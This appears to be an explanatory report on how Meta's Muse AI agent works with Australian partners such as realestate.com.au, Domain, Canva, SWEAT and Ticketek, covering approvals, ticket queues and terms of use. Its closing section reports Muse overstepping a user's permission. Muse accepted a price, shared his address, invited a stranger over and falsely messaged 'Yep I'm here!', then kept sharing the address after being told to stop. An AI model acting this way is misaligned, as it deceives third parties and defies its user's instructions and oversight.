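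Shopify warns automated visitors about its rules instead of blocking them all, and requires agents that buy on someone's behalf to include a human review. Muse's approval step appears to meet that requirement.

Walmart plans to give agents their own profiles within customers' accounts to keep their purchases separate from the customer's own, according to Koh. This should make it easier for customers to see what their agent bought. It could also help Walmart investigate disputed orders or stop a one-off gift from affecting the customer's recommendations, though Walmart has not announced either use. None of the Australian partners appears to have announced anything similar. If Muse orders from Kogan through a customer's account, the purchase may appear in the same order history as the customer's own purchases.

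## Searching for homes on realestate.com.au and Domain

Australians looking for a home mostly search two property portals, realestate.com.au and Domain, where agents advertise homes for sale and rent. Both are connecting to Muse, though it is not certain that either connector is live. Both have promised help with finding listings, and Domain also mentions suburb information. Neither has said that Muse can book an inspection, send an enquiry or lodge a rental application. Nobody appears to have published a test of either connector.

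### What the portals have announced

REA Group, which owns realestate.com.au, says Muse will find "accurate and up-to-date property listings" for buyers and renters. Dynamic Business reports that Domain's president, Jason Pellegrino, describes finding homes that match people's needs and "getting a quick read on suburbs".

Neither company has published the filters that Muse can use. The best available guide is an app that REA released for ChatGPT in February 2026. Elite Agent's *realestate.com.au launches its first real estate app for ChatGPT* explains that users can search by budget, bedrooms, bathrooms and features, then refine the results in conversation. The app shows homes on a map, with up to seven photos each.

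Roast's *realestate.com.au* (2026), a page in a tracker of ChatGPT apps, reproduces the instructions that REA gave the chatbot, as they stood in March. The app could only search for homes for sale and excluded rentals. It used MCP, the open standard that Muse's connectors may also use, so REA might be able to adapt it for Muse. But REA has promised to serve renters on Muse too, which would take some new work.

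The instructions also bar ChatGPT from estimating what someone can afford from their salary, saying which of two homes is the better buy, or looking for homes that are "good value". If a user asks what they can afford, ChatGPT must ask for a maximum price instead. REA presumably wants to avoid giving financial advice, since ChatGPT must refer such questions to licensed professionals. REA has not said whether the same rules apply in Muse.

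### A rental search, step by step

In an invented example, a renter asks Muse for a two-bedroom home in Melbourne for up to A$2,800 a month. It has to be within 40 minutes of an office in the city centre by public transport, and the landlord has to accept a dog. Muse would need to turn this into something a portal can search:

| Request | Likely search setting | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| A$2,800 a month | Up to A$646 a week | Dividing by four gives A$700, which is over budget |
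| Two bedrooms | At least two bedrooms | Few, as this is a standard filter |
| 40-minute commute | A list of suburbs | Travel times vary within a suburb |
| A dog | A pet filter or keyword | Some listings don't mention pets |

The monthly rent of A$2,800 needs converting because Australian listings usually give a weekly figure. A month is longer than four weeks, so the weekly rent is A$2,800 times 12, divided by 52.

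The commute is the hardest part because REA's instructions for ChatGPT require a location and describe no setting for travel time. If the Muse connector works the same way, Muse first has to choose suitable suburbs, perhaps with a map website in its browser, and then search them by name. The ChatGPT app also includes surrounding suburbs unless the user objects, which could add homes an hour from the office. Muse should check the journey from each address before recommending it.

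A portal could do more of this work itself. The American portal Realtor.com has a ChatGPT app that compares areas by commute time, according to WRE News' *Realtor.com Debuts App in ChatGPT* (2026). Neither realestate.com.au nor Domain has announced a similar feature for Muse.

A keyword search for "pets" could return listings that say "no pets" and miss suitable homes whose listings don't mention pets. Landlords in Victoria can't unreasonably refuse a tenant's request to keep a pet. It would be better for Muse to keep homes on the list when their listings don't mention pets, and note that the tenant still needs to check.

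If the search returns 34 homes, Muse might remove those that are too far away or clearly unsuitable for a dog and present the best six, with the rent, travel time and a link for each. It could then use Domain's information to describe the suburbs. Domain hasn't said what its "quick read" includes, but a user review on the App Store page for Domain's own app praises its historical sale and rental prices. Past rents would help the renter judge whether A$640 a week is high for the area.

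Muse might also repeat the search every morning in the background. This would help renters, since good homes can be rented within days, but neither portal has mentioned alerts through Muse.

### Inspections, enquiries and applications

The announced functions go no further than the shortlist and suburb information, but the portals' own apps do more. According to its App Store description, *Property and real estate search made simple*, the realestate.com.au app lets users contact an agent by phone or email and offers "one touch rental applications". Domain's app shows upcoming inspection times for shortlisted homes and lets users choose which to attend.

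Muse may be able to do some of these things without the portals' connectors, using the general abilities that Meta describes:

- **Inspections:** Muse could add an advertised inspection time to Google Calendar. This wouldn't register the renter with the real estate agent, so the agent might not expect them or tell them about a cancellation.
- **Enquiries:** Muse could email the agent from the user's Gmail account, with approval, if it can find an address. It could also try to fill in the portal's contact form in its browser.
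- **Rental applications:** Muse could in principle fill in the form, but applications often require identity documents and payslips. Renters have good reason to handle this step themselves until someone has tested it.

No one seems to have shown Muse doing any of this on either portal, and a portal could block its browser.

The connectors may well leave these steps to the portals. REA's ChatGPT app directs buyers to contact an agent, save a home or open the full listing on realestate.com.au. According to its announcement, *Search Homes and See What You Can Afford* (2026), Realtor.com's app sends people to its own site to arrange a tour. REA owns 20% of the company that runs Realtor.com, so a similar approach would be unsurprising. Both also have a commercial reason to bring people back to their own sites.

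### How the portals earn money

Searching for a home on either portal is free. Real estate agents pay to advertise there, and home sellers often cover the cost. In its annual report, REA Group (2026) puts its Australian residential revenue at A$1.29 billion for the year to June 2026, about 72% of its core revenue. Residential revenue rose 12% from the year before while the number of homes advertised for sale was flat, so the growth came mainly from earning more per listing.

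It does this partly by charging for more prominent listings. Its top listing tier is Premiere+, and sellers can pay extra for an upgrade called Luxe. REA says Premiere+ listings with Luxe attract 48% more "high-value" interactions than those without it. The figure may overstate the upgrade's effect, because people who pay for Luxe may also have more desirable homes.

As with advertising on Amazon, an agent could make this prominence less valuable. Muse could read 60 listings and pick out the six that meet the user's conditions, such as distance from the office, and a more expensive advertisement wouldn't help a home meet them.

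Portals could also lose visits. REA reports 146.4 million visits a month from 12.7 million people, or about 11.5 visits each. A renter whose AI agent checks for new listings might open the site only to look at the last few homes on a shortlist. REA would then have fewer chances to show advertisements or promote its mortgage business. REA also values what people reveal in conversational searches, such as their plans and preferences. If they have those conversations in Muse, Meta's system gets the details and REA may receive only a price range and a list of suburbs.

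REA still has reasons to take part. When it launched its ChatGPT app, product chief Jonathan Swift said that younger people in particular were starting to use AI tools to look for property. He planned to reach them early and then "continue to engage them on platform" (Mathur, 2026, *REA launches Australia's first ChatGPT property search app*). According to the annual report, the vast majority of people still prefer to search directly on realestate.com.au. So for now, Muse probably offers REA a modest number of extra users at little risk to its main business.

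Competition makes it harder for either portal to stay off Muse. Mediaweek's *CoStar expands its Aussie footprint by snapping up Homes.com.au* calls the two companies a "tight duopoly". CoStar Group, an American property company, bought Domain in August 2025 and promised to invest in it while lowering costs for its customers. Domain is still the smaller portal. REA claims 5.2 million more monthly visitors than its nearest competitor, which would put Domain at about 7.5 million. REA also says that 6.3 million people a month use realestate.com.au but not Domain. If Muse searches both portals, Domain could reach some of those people without persuading them to visit its site.

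Domain sued REA in May 2026 over its advertising claim that realestate.com.au attracts the buyer for nine in ten homes that are listed there and go on to sell. Domain calls the campaign misleading, while REA stands by the claim. Lauer (2026), in *Judge orders REA to disclose documents*, reports that REA must hand over its communications with Deloitte, which reviewed the figures. The case helps explain why both companies would want to be in Muse, because sellers pay for access to buyers. If many buyers begin their search with an AI agent, sellers will have less reason to pay for a portal that the agent can't search.

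### The portals' own AI tools

REA is also building AI search into its own site. *REA bets on AI assistance to bolster property search* (Crotty, 2026) describes five features that the company promoted together in August 2026. AI Search lets people type an ordinary sentence instead of setting filters. AI Assistant, which had just reached all members, can find listings, check affordability and compare homes. The other three are 3D tours with floor plans, short walkthrough videos and CampaignAssist, which advises real estate agents on how to improve a listing's performance.

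The tools overlap with what REA and Domain have announced for Muse:

| Tool | Where people use it | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Search | realestate.com.au | Searching in ordinary language |
| AI Assistant | realestate.com.au | Finding and comparing homes, checking affordability |
| REA's ChatGPT app | ChatGPT | Finding homes for sale |
| REA's Muse connector | Muse | Finding homes to buy or rent (announced) |
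| Domain's Muse connector | Muse | Finding homes and suburb information (announced) |

The clearest difference between REA's own assistant and its ChatGPT app is that REA lets its assistant help with questions about affordability but told ChatGPT to refuse them. REA may be more comfortable with a tool whose answers it can control. Keeping the more advanced functions on its own site also gives people a reason to go there.

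REA also has a tool for homeowners. *REA Group unveils OpenAI-powered realAssist* (Mathur, 2025) describes a chatbot that explains the site's estimate of the value of a member's home. The tool is aimed at possible sellers, whom REA can then refer to real estate agents, so it has little to do with the searches announced for Muse.

It is less clear what AI search Domain offers on its own site. Its owner, CoStar Group, launched an AI search tool in 2026 for Apartments.com, its American rental site. CoStar could adapt that tool for Domain, but it would need Australian listings and rental terms.

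For a simple search, a portal's own tool may be just as good as Muse and easier to set up. Muse is more useful when the search depends on other information, such as a calendar showing which days the renter works in the office. In theory, it could also search both portals at once.

### Which homes Muse shows

Neither Meta nor the portals have said whether Muse combines results from realestate.com.au and Domain. If the user connects both, Muse could send each the same search and merge the results. It would have to recognise that "3/12 Smith Street" and "Unit 3, 12 Smith Street" are the same home, and work out which rent was current if the real estate agent had updated only one listing.

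REA's instructions for ChatGPT prohibit exporting listings as tables or spreadsheets and allow only conversational summaries. If a similar rule applies to Muse, it could be unable to compare every home from both portals in one spreadsheet, though it might still recommend a few from each. Users who want results from both portals can ask Muse to search each one and name the source of every listing.

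Meta and the portals have also not disclosed whether a seller who pays for prominence on a portal gets a better position in Muse. There is no sign that sellers can pay Meta for a better position. Relevant Audience's *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys* notes that Meta's announcement of the US launch included no product for advertisers.

Payment could still affect which homes Muse receives. The ChatGPT app returns 20 homes by default and 50 at most. If the Muse connector has similar limits and 60 homes match, which ones Muse gets first would depend on the portal's ranking. The ChatGPT app can sort by price, newest listing or relevance, but REA doesn't appear to have explained how it measures relevance or whether Premiere+ listings have an advantage. If they do, Muse could assess its 20 homes fairly and still miss a cheaper one ranked lower. The same could happen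 when Muse uses its browser if it reads only the first page of results.

Users can reduce this risk by asking Muse to sort by price or date, which leaves less room for paid placement. Searching one suburb at a time should also help. If the 60 homes are spread evenly over four suburbs, each search returns about 15, below the default limit. With the ChatGPT app, this would probably take four separate messages, because REA instructs the chatbot to combine suburbs into one search even when the user asks it not to.

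## Making designs with Canva and following workouts with SWEAT

Muse users would get designs from Canva and workouts from SWEAT, instead of finding a product or a home. Canva has named three things people could make with Muse and documents its links to other AI assistants in detail. Much less information is available about SWEAT, and it is unclear from the launch coverage whether Muse can choose a program, schedule workouts or see which ones a member has finished.

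### What Canva has announced

People without design training use Canva to make posters, invitations and presentations, often by adapting a template. Dynamic Business reports that Bryant Lee, Canva's global head of partnerships, gave three examples for the Australian launch: a dinner party invitation, a "quick social media asset" (such as an image for an Instagram post) and a proposal deck made from notes of a customer meeting.

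Meta had announced Canva as a connector partner seven weeks earlier. *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists Canva, Slack, Zoom and the rival design tool Figma among the connectors for Muse for Small Business, a package of tools that Meta launched on 29 September. A Canva connector may therefore have been ready before the Australian launch, at least for small businesses. But Hutchinson does not describe anyone using it, and there seems to be no published test of Muse making a Canva design.

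### What Canva offers other AI assistants

Canva's help page on connecting an assistant links to instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, but not Muse. Canva provides these connections through an MCP server, which lets an assistant do things such as create or resize a design. Canva launched the server in June 2025 and removed the waiting list for developers in November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Canva opens its design tools to more AI assistants* (2026). Muse may well use the same server, though Meta has not said so.

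The table, drawn mostly from Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits*, shows the main functions and the plans that include them. A brand kit is a company's saved logos, colours and fonts, and a brand template is a design that its staff can reuse.

| Function | Example | Canva plan |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a design | Making a birthday card from a description | All plans |
| Editing a design | Correcting the date on a poster | All plans |
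| Finding and reading designs | Getting the presenter notes from a slide deck | All plans |
| Importing a file | Turning a PDF into a Canva design | All plans |
| Exporting a design | Saving a deck as a PDF or PowerPoint file | All plans, with higher quality on Pro and above |
| Resizing a design | Turning a square post into an Instagram story | Pro and above, with a limited trial on Free |
| Using brand kits and templates | Starting from the company's sales deck | Pro and above |
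| Filling a template automatically | Putting each guest's name on an invitation | Pro and above |

Muse may have only some of these functions, since Canva warns in its list of assistant actions that they vary between assistants. In Claude, for example, Canva has combined nine design tools into two and added the ability to insert text and pages. Users can ask Muse what its Canva connector can do and use Canva itself for anything else.

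Canva's pages conflict on which plans can fill templates automatically. The list of assistant actions limits this to Enterprise, Canva's plan for large organisations. The help page on connecting an assistant says that every plan except Free and Pro Lite includes it, which fits the developer documentation much better. The Enterprise restriction is probably out of date, so someone with Canva Pro can probably use the feature if Muse supports it. Canva plans to introduce usage limits for it.

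Lee's first two examples should work with a free Canva account if Muse can create and export designs. An export may fail if the design contains premium elements, such as a paid illustration, that the user has no licence for. Replacing the illustration with a free one should solve this.

A free Canva account also has a monthly AI allowance. Generating a design can count towards it, and if it runs out, AI-powered actions may pause until the allowance refreshes. This allowance is separate from Muse's weekly limit, so paying for a larger Muse plan presumably wouldn't increase it.

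Canva also limits how quickly an assistant can use each tool, which could slow down a large batch of invitations. If each of 120 invitations needs its own request, filling in the template would take at least two minutes at 60 requests a minute. Exporting them separately, at 20 a minute, would take another six minutes.

### From meeting notes to a proposal deck

Lee's third example is the most demanding, because Muse has to understand the notes and Canva has to match the company's style. Suppose a landscape designer has met a café owner about a courtyard. The notes say that the owner wants 30 seats, shade and an opening by March, for "about 15k, check GST". They also say that the owner seemed nervous about the cost. If Muse has the functions that Canva offers other assistants, the work might go as follows:

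1. The designer pastes the notes into Muse, or asks it to find them in Gmail. Muse picks out what belongs in a proposal and leaves out the remark about the owner's nerves.
2. Muse drafts the text for six slides. The notes don't settle whether the A$15,000 includes GST, so Muse should ask the designer before it writes a price.
3. Muse searches Canva for the company's proposal template. If there isn't one, it can look for a brand kit.
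4. Muse sends Canva the text and a description of the deck. Canva creates the presentation, either from the template or as a new design.
5. Muse checks the slides and corrects any mistakes, such as a heading that doesn't fit. According to Canva's testing guide for developers, edits stay in draft until the assistant commits them, which means saving them to the design.
6. The designer opens the deck in Canva, makes any final changes and exports it as a PDF for the café owner.

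The result is an editable Canva design. If the café owner asks for 36 seats, the designer can change the number in Canva or ask Muse to do it, without rebuilding the slide. An image generator would usually have to produce the whole slide again and might change other parts of it.

Matching the company's style is most likely to require a paid plan, since brand kits and templates come with Pro and above. On a free plan, Muse could still describe the company's colours to Canva and upload its logo, because Canva lets assistants upload images on every plan. The deck might look close enough for a small business, but someone would have to check the fonts and colours each time.

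It is not clear which of these steps would need the designer's approval. Muse might create a deck without asking, but it should stop before emailing the deck to the café owner. The designer should check the price and dates then, since a wrong number can be easy to miss in a polished deck.

### Whose Canva account Muse uses

With Canva's existing MCP connections, each person signs in to their own Canva account, and the assistant gets the same access to each design as that person. GeekRadar gives the example of a concert promoter who has a view-only link to a poster. The promoter can ask an assistant to correct the door time, but Canva won't allow the change unless the poster's owner lets the promoter edit it. Paying for Canva Pro doesn't help, because a subscription adds tools but doesn't give rights to other people's files.

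Someone with permission can change a design that colleagues also use, so if the landscape designer wants to reuse an old proposal, it is safer to ask Muse to copy it and edit the copy. Canva offers assistants a copying tool that leaves the original unchanged.

A team's administrator can also turn off Canva's AI connector, which stops existing connections from working. Administrators can separately turn off Magic Design, the Canva feature that generates designs for assistants. An employee with a paid plan might therefore be unable to make the proposal deck at work but could still make a party invitation with a personal account.

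Canva also has service accounts, which let a company's software create designs without each customer signing in. A ticketing company could use one to make a social media image for every new concert, and would pay for the usage itself. Meta could in theory offer Canva designs to Muse users in a similar way, but neither company has announced this, so Muse users will probably need their own Canva accounts.

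### What SWEAT offers and what Meta has promised

SWEAT is an Australian fitness app co-founded by the personal trainer Kayla Itsines. It offers workout programs, mainly for women, in styles such as strength training, high-intensity training, yoga and Pilates. A program sets out several weeks of workouts, and the app demonstrates the exercises.

Meta promotes Muse as an agent that "turns long-term goals into action plans". Getting fit is one such goal, and SWEAT could supply the workouts. But Meta makes this claim about Muse in general, and Muse could write a basic exercise plan without SWEAT, so the claim doesn't show what the connector would add.

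SWEAT's chief executive, Damien Mavroudis, did not explain this either in the statement Dynamic Business quotes. He said the company was "already using AI across Sweat to improve the experience for our members". He was describing SWEAT's own use of AI, which might include recommending workouts in its app, and the quote does not mention anything a member could ask Muse to do. Dynamic Business may have quoted only part of a longer statement.

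Muse launched in the US with connectors for other health and fitness companies, including Peloton, which sells exercise bikes and classes. SWEAT would still have to decide which information and functions to share.

### Choosing, scheduling and tracking workouts

The launch coverage does not say whether Muse can choose a SWEAT program, schedule its sessions or read a member's workout history. Muse could do a simpler version of each task without the connector:

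| Task | What Muse could do without the connector | What SWEAT would need to share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program | Suggest one from public descriptions | The full list of programs and the member's current one |
| Scheduling sessions | Add workout times to Google Calendar | The order and length of the sessions |
| Reading workout history | Ask the member what they did | A record of completed workouts |

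Scheduling is the easiest of the three because Meta already lists Google Calendar as a connector in Australia. If a user wants to exercise for 40 minutes three times a week, Muse could find free times, avoid the evenings when the user works late and add the sessions to the calendar. These entries would only be reminders, though. Adding or moving them wouldn't select a workout or change anything else in SWEAT.

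Choosing a program takes more information. Someone who has two dumbbells and a sore knee needs different workouts from someone who trains at a gym. Muse could ask about equipment and injuries, or use details from an earlier chat, and compare them with SWEAT's descriptions. With access to the full list of programs, it could also check the exercises and leave out a program with a lot of jumping. Users with an injury should still ask a doctor or physiotherapist.

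Workout history matters most once a program is under way. Suppose a member starts a 12-week program with three sessions a week. After four weeks, the calendar shows 12 sessions, but the member has skipped three, so the next should be session 10. If Muse can see only the calendar, it may assume the member completed all 12 and suggest session 13. In a program that gets harder every week, that could mean heavier weights or more repetitions than the member is ready for. The member can correct Muse, but then has to keep track of the program themselves.

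A connector that shared completed workouts would avoid this problem. With read-only access, Muse could find the next session but not reschedule it in the app. Ideally, the connector would also accept changes from Muse, so that moving a session in the calendar moved it in SWEAT. Some members may prefer not to share their workout history, since it is health information.

The built-in browser is probably less useful for SWEAT than for shopping. A shop usually sells the same products on its website as in its app, but SWEAT members mostly follow their workouts in a phone app, which a web browser can't operate. If the connector arrives late or does very little, Muse may have no good way to reach a member's program.

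### Whether Muse users need a SWEAT subscription

The launch coverage does not mention a subscription requirement, a free trial for Muse users or a discount. SWEAT sells access to its programs by subscription, so members would probably still need to pay for a subscription and link their account to Muse. There is no sign that Muse's own paid plans include SWEAT.

A limited version might work without a subscription. SWEAT could let Muse describe its programs to anyone and charge only when a user wants to start one. This would help SWEAT find new members, just as the property portals hope to reach new users through chatbots. But it is only a possibility, and people who don't already use SWEAT have little reason to subscribe just for the Muse connector until they can see what it does.

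Muse might also offer to sign the user up for a subscription. Subscriptions usually renew automatically, so the user should check the renewal price as well as the first payment before approving one. A single-use virtual card would not suit renewals. The coverage does not say how Muse would handle renewals or whether it could cancel the subscription later.

### How much each company has disclosed

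Canva has disclosed far more than SWEAT, but mostly about its connections in general. Its public documentation covers individual tools, plan requirements and account permissions, which gives Muse users a good idea of what could be possible. Canva has said little about Muse itself beyond Lee's three examples. SWEAT gives no example of a task in the launch coverage.

Canva's connector is also easier to try. Once it appears in Muse, someone with a free Canva account can ask Muse to design an invitation, then open the result and check whether the text is editable. Existing SWEAT members can look at the permissions when they link their account. A request to see completed workouts would suggest that Muse can follow their progress, and a request to change their schedule that it can move sessions in the app.

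## Finding and buying event tickets through Ticketek

Ticketek sells tickets to concerts, sport and other live events on behalf of venues and promoters. Meta says Australians will be able to use Muse to find events and buy tickets on Ticketek. They can also connect Muse to Ticketmaster, a competitor of Ticketek, but only to find events and compare tickets and seats. It is unclear whether a Ticketek purchase would finish inside Muse or on Ticketek's own site. In either case, the buyer could lose their seats at a popular concert because of the approval step.

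### What Ticketek expects to gain

Ticketek's launch statement is mostly about venues. Karen Chapple, its chief customer and product officer, said that when fans can "find and book more easily", venues and content owners get "stronger demand, richer data and more ways to reach audiences", according to Dynamic Business. "Book" fits Meta's promise of ticket purchases, but Chapple did not say where fans would pay.

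The claim about demand is most plausible for lesser-known events. A stadium concert can sell out in an hour without an agent's help, but a comedian with 80 unsold seats on a Wednesday might sell some of them if Muse suggests the show to people who are free that evening.

The richer data is harder to identify. Ticketek already records who buys each ticket. The new information would be what people ask for before they buy, such as live music near Parramatta for under A$60, but Ticketek would get it only if Muse passed it on. Neither Meta nor Ticketek has said that will happen. Ticketek could even end up with less data, as could the property portals.

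### Where the purchase happens

Ticketmaster's connector shows event details, seating options and prices in real time, according to Schwenger, and Muse can suggest events that match the user's interests. *Live Music Industry News Roundup* (Houghton, 2026) reported at the US launch that fans then complete the purchase on Ticketmaster's marketplace. Meta's description of the Australian connector doesn't suggest that this has changed.

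Ticketmaster's ChatGPT app also sends buyers to the marketplace, according to Far Out Magazine's *A marriage made in hell*. But IQ Magazine's *Google Gemini becomes Ticketmaster’s latest AI tool integration* describes the Gemini link as an attempt to let people complete purchases inside Google's assistant. Ticketmaster might therefore add a checkout to Muse later.

Meta promises that Muse users can buy tickets through Ticketek, but Ticketek's *When do tickets go on sale?* says official tickets are available only from its website, app and agencies. Ticketek may not have updated the page for Muse, or Muse might find the tickets and send the user to Ticketek's website to pay, which Meta could still describe as buying through Ticketek. No one seems to have shown a Ticketek purchase in Muse.

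Ticketek is cautious with its own AI chatbot, Stella, which answers questions and guides people to information on the site. Ticketek's *Chatbot Terms & Conditions* tell customers not to give Stella their username or password and not to rely on it alone when deciding what to buy. A Muse connector that booked tickets through a customer's account would do much more than Stella does, so the first version may do less than Meta's description suggests.

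### A booking for two people

Two friends in Brisbane might want to see a comedy show in March for no more than A$200 in total. Ticketek has not published the connector's functions, so this example uses Ticketek's ordinary booking rules to work out what Muse would have to do.

To find the right show, Muse may need to search both Ticketek and Ticketmaster. Ticketek handled Taylor Swift's 2024 Australian tour, for example, while Tennis Australia's *Ticket Conditions of Sale and Entry* (2025) refers buyers for the 2026 Australian Open to Ticketmaster's terms. A user who connects only one company could think an event has no tickets when the other is selling them.

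Ticketek charges one service and handling fee per transaction, regardless of the number of tickets. If the fee is A$8, the friends have A$192 of their A$200 left for tickets, or A$96 each. A search for seats up to A$100 would include some that are over budget. Buying both tickets together avoids a second fee.

Muse might then find these seats, with invented prices:

| Seats | Price each | Total with fee | Problem |
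|---|---:|---:|---|
| Row C, centre | A$99 | A$206 | Over budget |
| Row D, accessible seating | A$89 | A$186 | For people with access needs and their companions |
| Row F, two of three free seats | A$95 | A$198 | Leaves a single seat unsold |
| Row M, at the end of four free seats | A$89 | A$186 | None |

Row F looks like the best choice within the budget, but Ticketek doesn't let buyers leave a single seat between bookings. Row F has a gap of three seats, and buying two neighbouring seats would leave one, so the website should reject the choice. Row M works because two seats would remain.

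The accessible seats cost the same as Row M and are closer to the stage, but under Ticketek's terms of sale, anyone who buys them declares that they or someone in their party has a disability that requires them. If Muse chose these seats just for the view, it would be making a false declaration on the user's behalf, and Ticketek could cancel the order.

Ticketek may display seat numbers when someone buys general admission tickets, but only to track the tickets in its system. People in general admission areas stand or sit wherever they like, so Muse should not recommend one of these tickets as a "front-row seat".

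Muse would then ask the user to approve the show, date, venue, seats and total. The date and venue are worth checking carefully, especially for a touring show, because Ticketek doesn't offer refunds when a customer's plans change. The payment process depends on whether the connector includes checkout.

Some promoters hold tickets back until 24 to 48 hours before the event. If Muse treated the delay as a failed booking and ordered again, the duplicate could take the user over the event's ticket limit, and Ticketek may then cancel any or all of their orders.

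### Why waiting for approval could lose the seats

When a popular event goes on sale, Ticketek sends people to a waiting page called the Lounge and lets them through as space becomes available. They then have a limited time to pay before Ticketek releases their tickets to others. Ticketek's help page doesn't list the time limit. Moshtix, another Australian ticket seller, allows 10 minutes, according to its page *Why is there a time limit for checking out*. Ticketmaster's time limit varies with demand, according to its page of the same name.

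With a 10-minute timer, a sale might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The sale opens and Muse waits in the queue |
| 10:37 | Muse reaches the seat map |
| 10:39 | Muse selects two seats and the timer starts |
| 10:41 | Muse fills in the booking and asks for approval |
| 10:49 | The timer runs out and the seats go back on sale |
| 10:50 | The user comes out of a meeting and approves the purchase |

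Muse finished its steps in four minutes, but the user had only eight minutes to notice the payment request, read it and respond. A person who books without an agent is already looking at the screen when the timer starts. The payment request can also stay open after the hold on the seats expires. Link keeps its requests open for at least 10 minutes, so an approval at 10:50 would still be valid. Muse would then need to find other seats, and the user would have to approve any higher price.

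Missing a turn in the queue can set a buyer back just as much. The Royal Australian Mint, which uses a virtual queue for its online shop, makes customers start again if they miss theirs. An agent should be good at catching its turn because it can watch a page for hours. But arriving early wouldn't necessarily get it a better place, since the Mint's queue gives everyone who arrives before opening a random position. Ticketek also warns that customers who log in too early may time out and lose their place.

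Muse could reduce the delay by asking for approval while it is still in the queue. For example, the user could agree to any two seats in certain sections for up to A$300, and Muse could pay as soon as it finds a pair. Meta says every purchase needs approval, but it doesn't seem to have said whether users can give it before Muse has chosen the exact seats. Approving early would also stop the user from rejecting seats with a poor view.

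For now, the safest approach is to keep the phone nearby and be ready to take over from Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that users can see Muse's built-in browser, so someone could let Muse wait in the queue and then choose the seats themselves. Joining the queue separately on a laptop is riskier, because Ticketek warns that using several browsers or devices can slow access and interfere with a booking.

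Muse may be more useful after the first rush for tickets. More can become available when other buyers run out of time to complete their purchase or when a promoter releases extra tickets. Few people want to spend an afternoon checking for them, but Muse could do it in the background, provided it doesn't check so often that Ticketek mistakes it for a bot.

### How an agent differs from a ticket bot

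A ticket bot is software that buys tickets automatically, often in bulk for resale. Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, says Ticketmaster was blocking 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025. This is presumably the number of individual requests, so far fewer people would be running the bots.

A recent American lawsuit describes the kind of buying that ticket companies want to stop. According to Houghton (2026) in *Live Music Industry News*, the US government accuses the reseller REPS & Co of opening thousands of accounts on sites including Ticketmaster to get around purchase limits, and of making more than US$120 million in profit. By contrast, someone who asks Muse for two comedy tickets uses one account, stays within the limit and plans to attend the show.

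Muse's requests come from Meta's cloud, so a ticket website, like other online shops, may struggle to distinguish a thousand fans with their own agents from one reseller with a thousand accounts. With a connector, Ticketek could apply the ticket limit to each customer. If Muse uses its browser instead, Ticketek's defences are more likely to block it.

Customers could also misuse Muse to buy tickets for resale. Ticketek monitors its systems for suspicious or bulk buying, and it can link orders by name, email address, billing address or card number. Single-use virtual cards would make the card number less useful for linking orders, but the other details could still reveal repeat orders.

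### Whether the rules cover agents

Ticketek's Australian terms of sale don't mention bots or AI agents. They limit how many tickets a customer can buy and prohibit resale at a premium without permission, and the two friends in Brisbane would comply with both rules. But the terms also incorporate separate website terms, which may be stricter. On its British site, Ticketek prohibits the use of a robot "for any unauthorised purposes" and may cancel the tickets of customers who break this rule. If the Australian site has a similar rule, a purchase through Ticketek's own connector would presumably count as authorised, but one through Muse's browser might not.

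Ticketmaster's terms are stricter about automation, prohibiting automated access without the company's written permission. This is according to a copy of the terms published by ConductAtlas, and the copy appears to be the American version. Ticketmaster has presumably given permission for its connector, but that may not cover buying tickets through Muse's browser.

Australian state law is less clear. Ticketek warns that reselling tickets can lead to criminal penalties in some circumstances, and refers customers to their state's consumer affairs or fair trading website. Specific laws also cover some events. Victoria's Major Events Act 2009, for example, applies alongside the Australian Open's ticket conditions. Ticketek's guidance doesn't explain whether any state's rules cover an agent that buys for one customer.

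The answer would depend on what each law prohibits. A ban on exceeding ticket limits wouldn't affect someone who uses Muse to buy two tickets, but a ban on all automated purchases could. According to ConductAtlas, the US law on ticket bots prohibits software that gets around purchase limits or security measures. Under a law like that, an agent could cause legal trouble even when buying a single ticket if it bypassed a test designed to keep bots out.

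Resale is a more immediate risk for ordinary users. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate a higher price for a used car, but doing the same with a spare concert ticket could break Ticketek's terms. If a friend drops out and Muse advertises their A$89 ticket for A$120, Ticketek may cancel it without a refund. Even resale at the original price may not be allowed for every event. Frontier Touring (2023), the promoter of Taylor Swift's Australian tour, allowed resale only through Ticketek's official platform, except where the law expressly permitted otherwise. Users should check the event's conditions before Muse lists a ticket.

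## Privacy, mistakes and who is responsible

Meta warns people who sign up for Muse that the agent may make mistakes and urges them to review its work, according to Koh. The warning matters more as users connect more accounts, because an error can then affect their home, health or money as well as a restaurant booking. It is often unclear who should pay for a mistake. After a bad purchase, the user could have a claim against the shop, the payment provider or Meta, or no claim. Australia's main consumer laws were written before shopping agents existed.

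### How reliable Muse has been

Published tests suggest that Muse is better at gathering information than at completing tasks in other companies' systems. It failed to cancel Koh's restaurant booking or complete any of PYMNTS's purchases. Each tester tried too few tasks to estimate an error rate. The results are also a poor guide to how well Muse works with the Australian partners, because neither tester appears to have used a connector like theirs.

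Sheasha writes that Meta's own staff had used Muse since early 2026 and that letting it run unattended in their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta expects its safeguards to make mistakes rarer and less harmful, but not to eliminate them.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

A failed purchase mostly wastes the user's time, but Muse can do more harm when it does something the user didn't want. The Canadian tech reviewer Matt Robb discovered this in late September 2026, when he was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and didn't realise that a buyer was coming to collect it. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes screenshots in which Muse negotiated with the buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged the pickup.

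The buyer drove to the building with his wife and daughter. When he messaged from outside, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. The messages came from Robb's account, so the buyer had no reason to suspect he was dealing with software. He waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

Muse may not have exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had chosen a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages. He had also given it the pickup address, but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse apparently treated permission to reply as permission to accept a lower price and invite a stranger over. Meta was investigating when Sood wrote about the case.

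Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but it shared the address again when he tested the instruction with friends. If so, this is the more worrying failure, because the instruction was hard to misunderstand.

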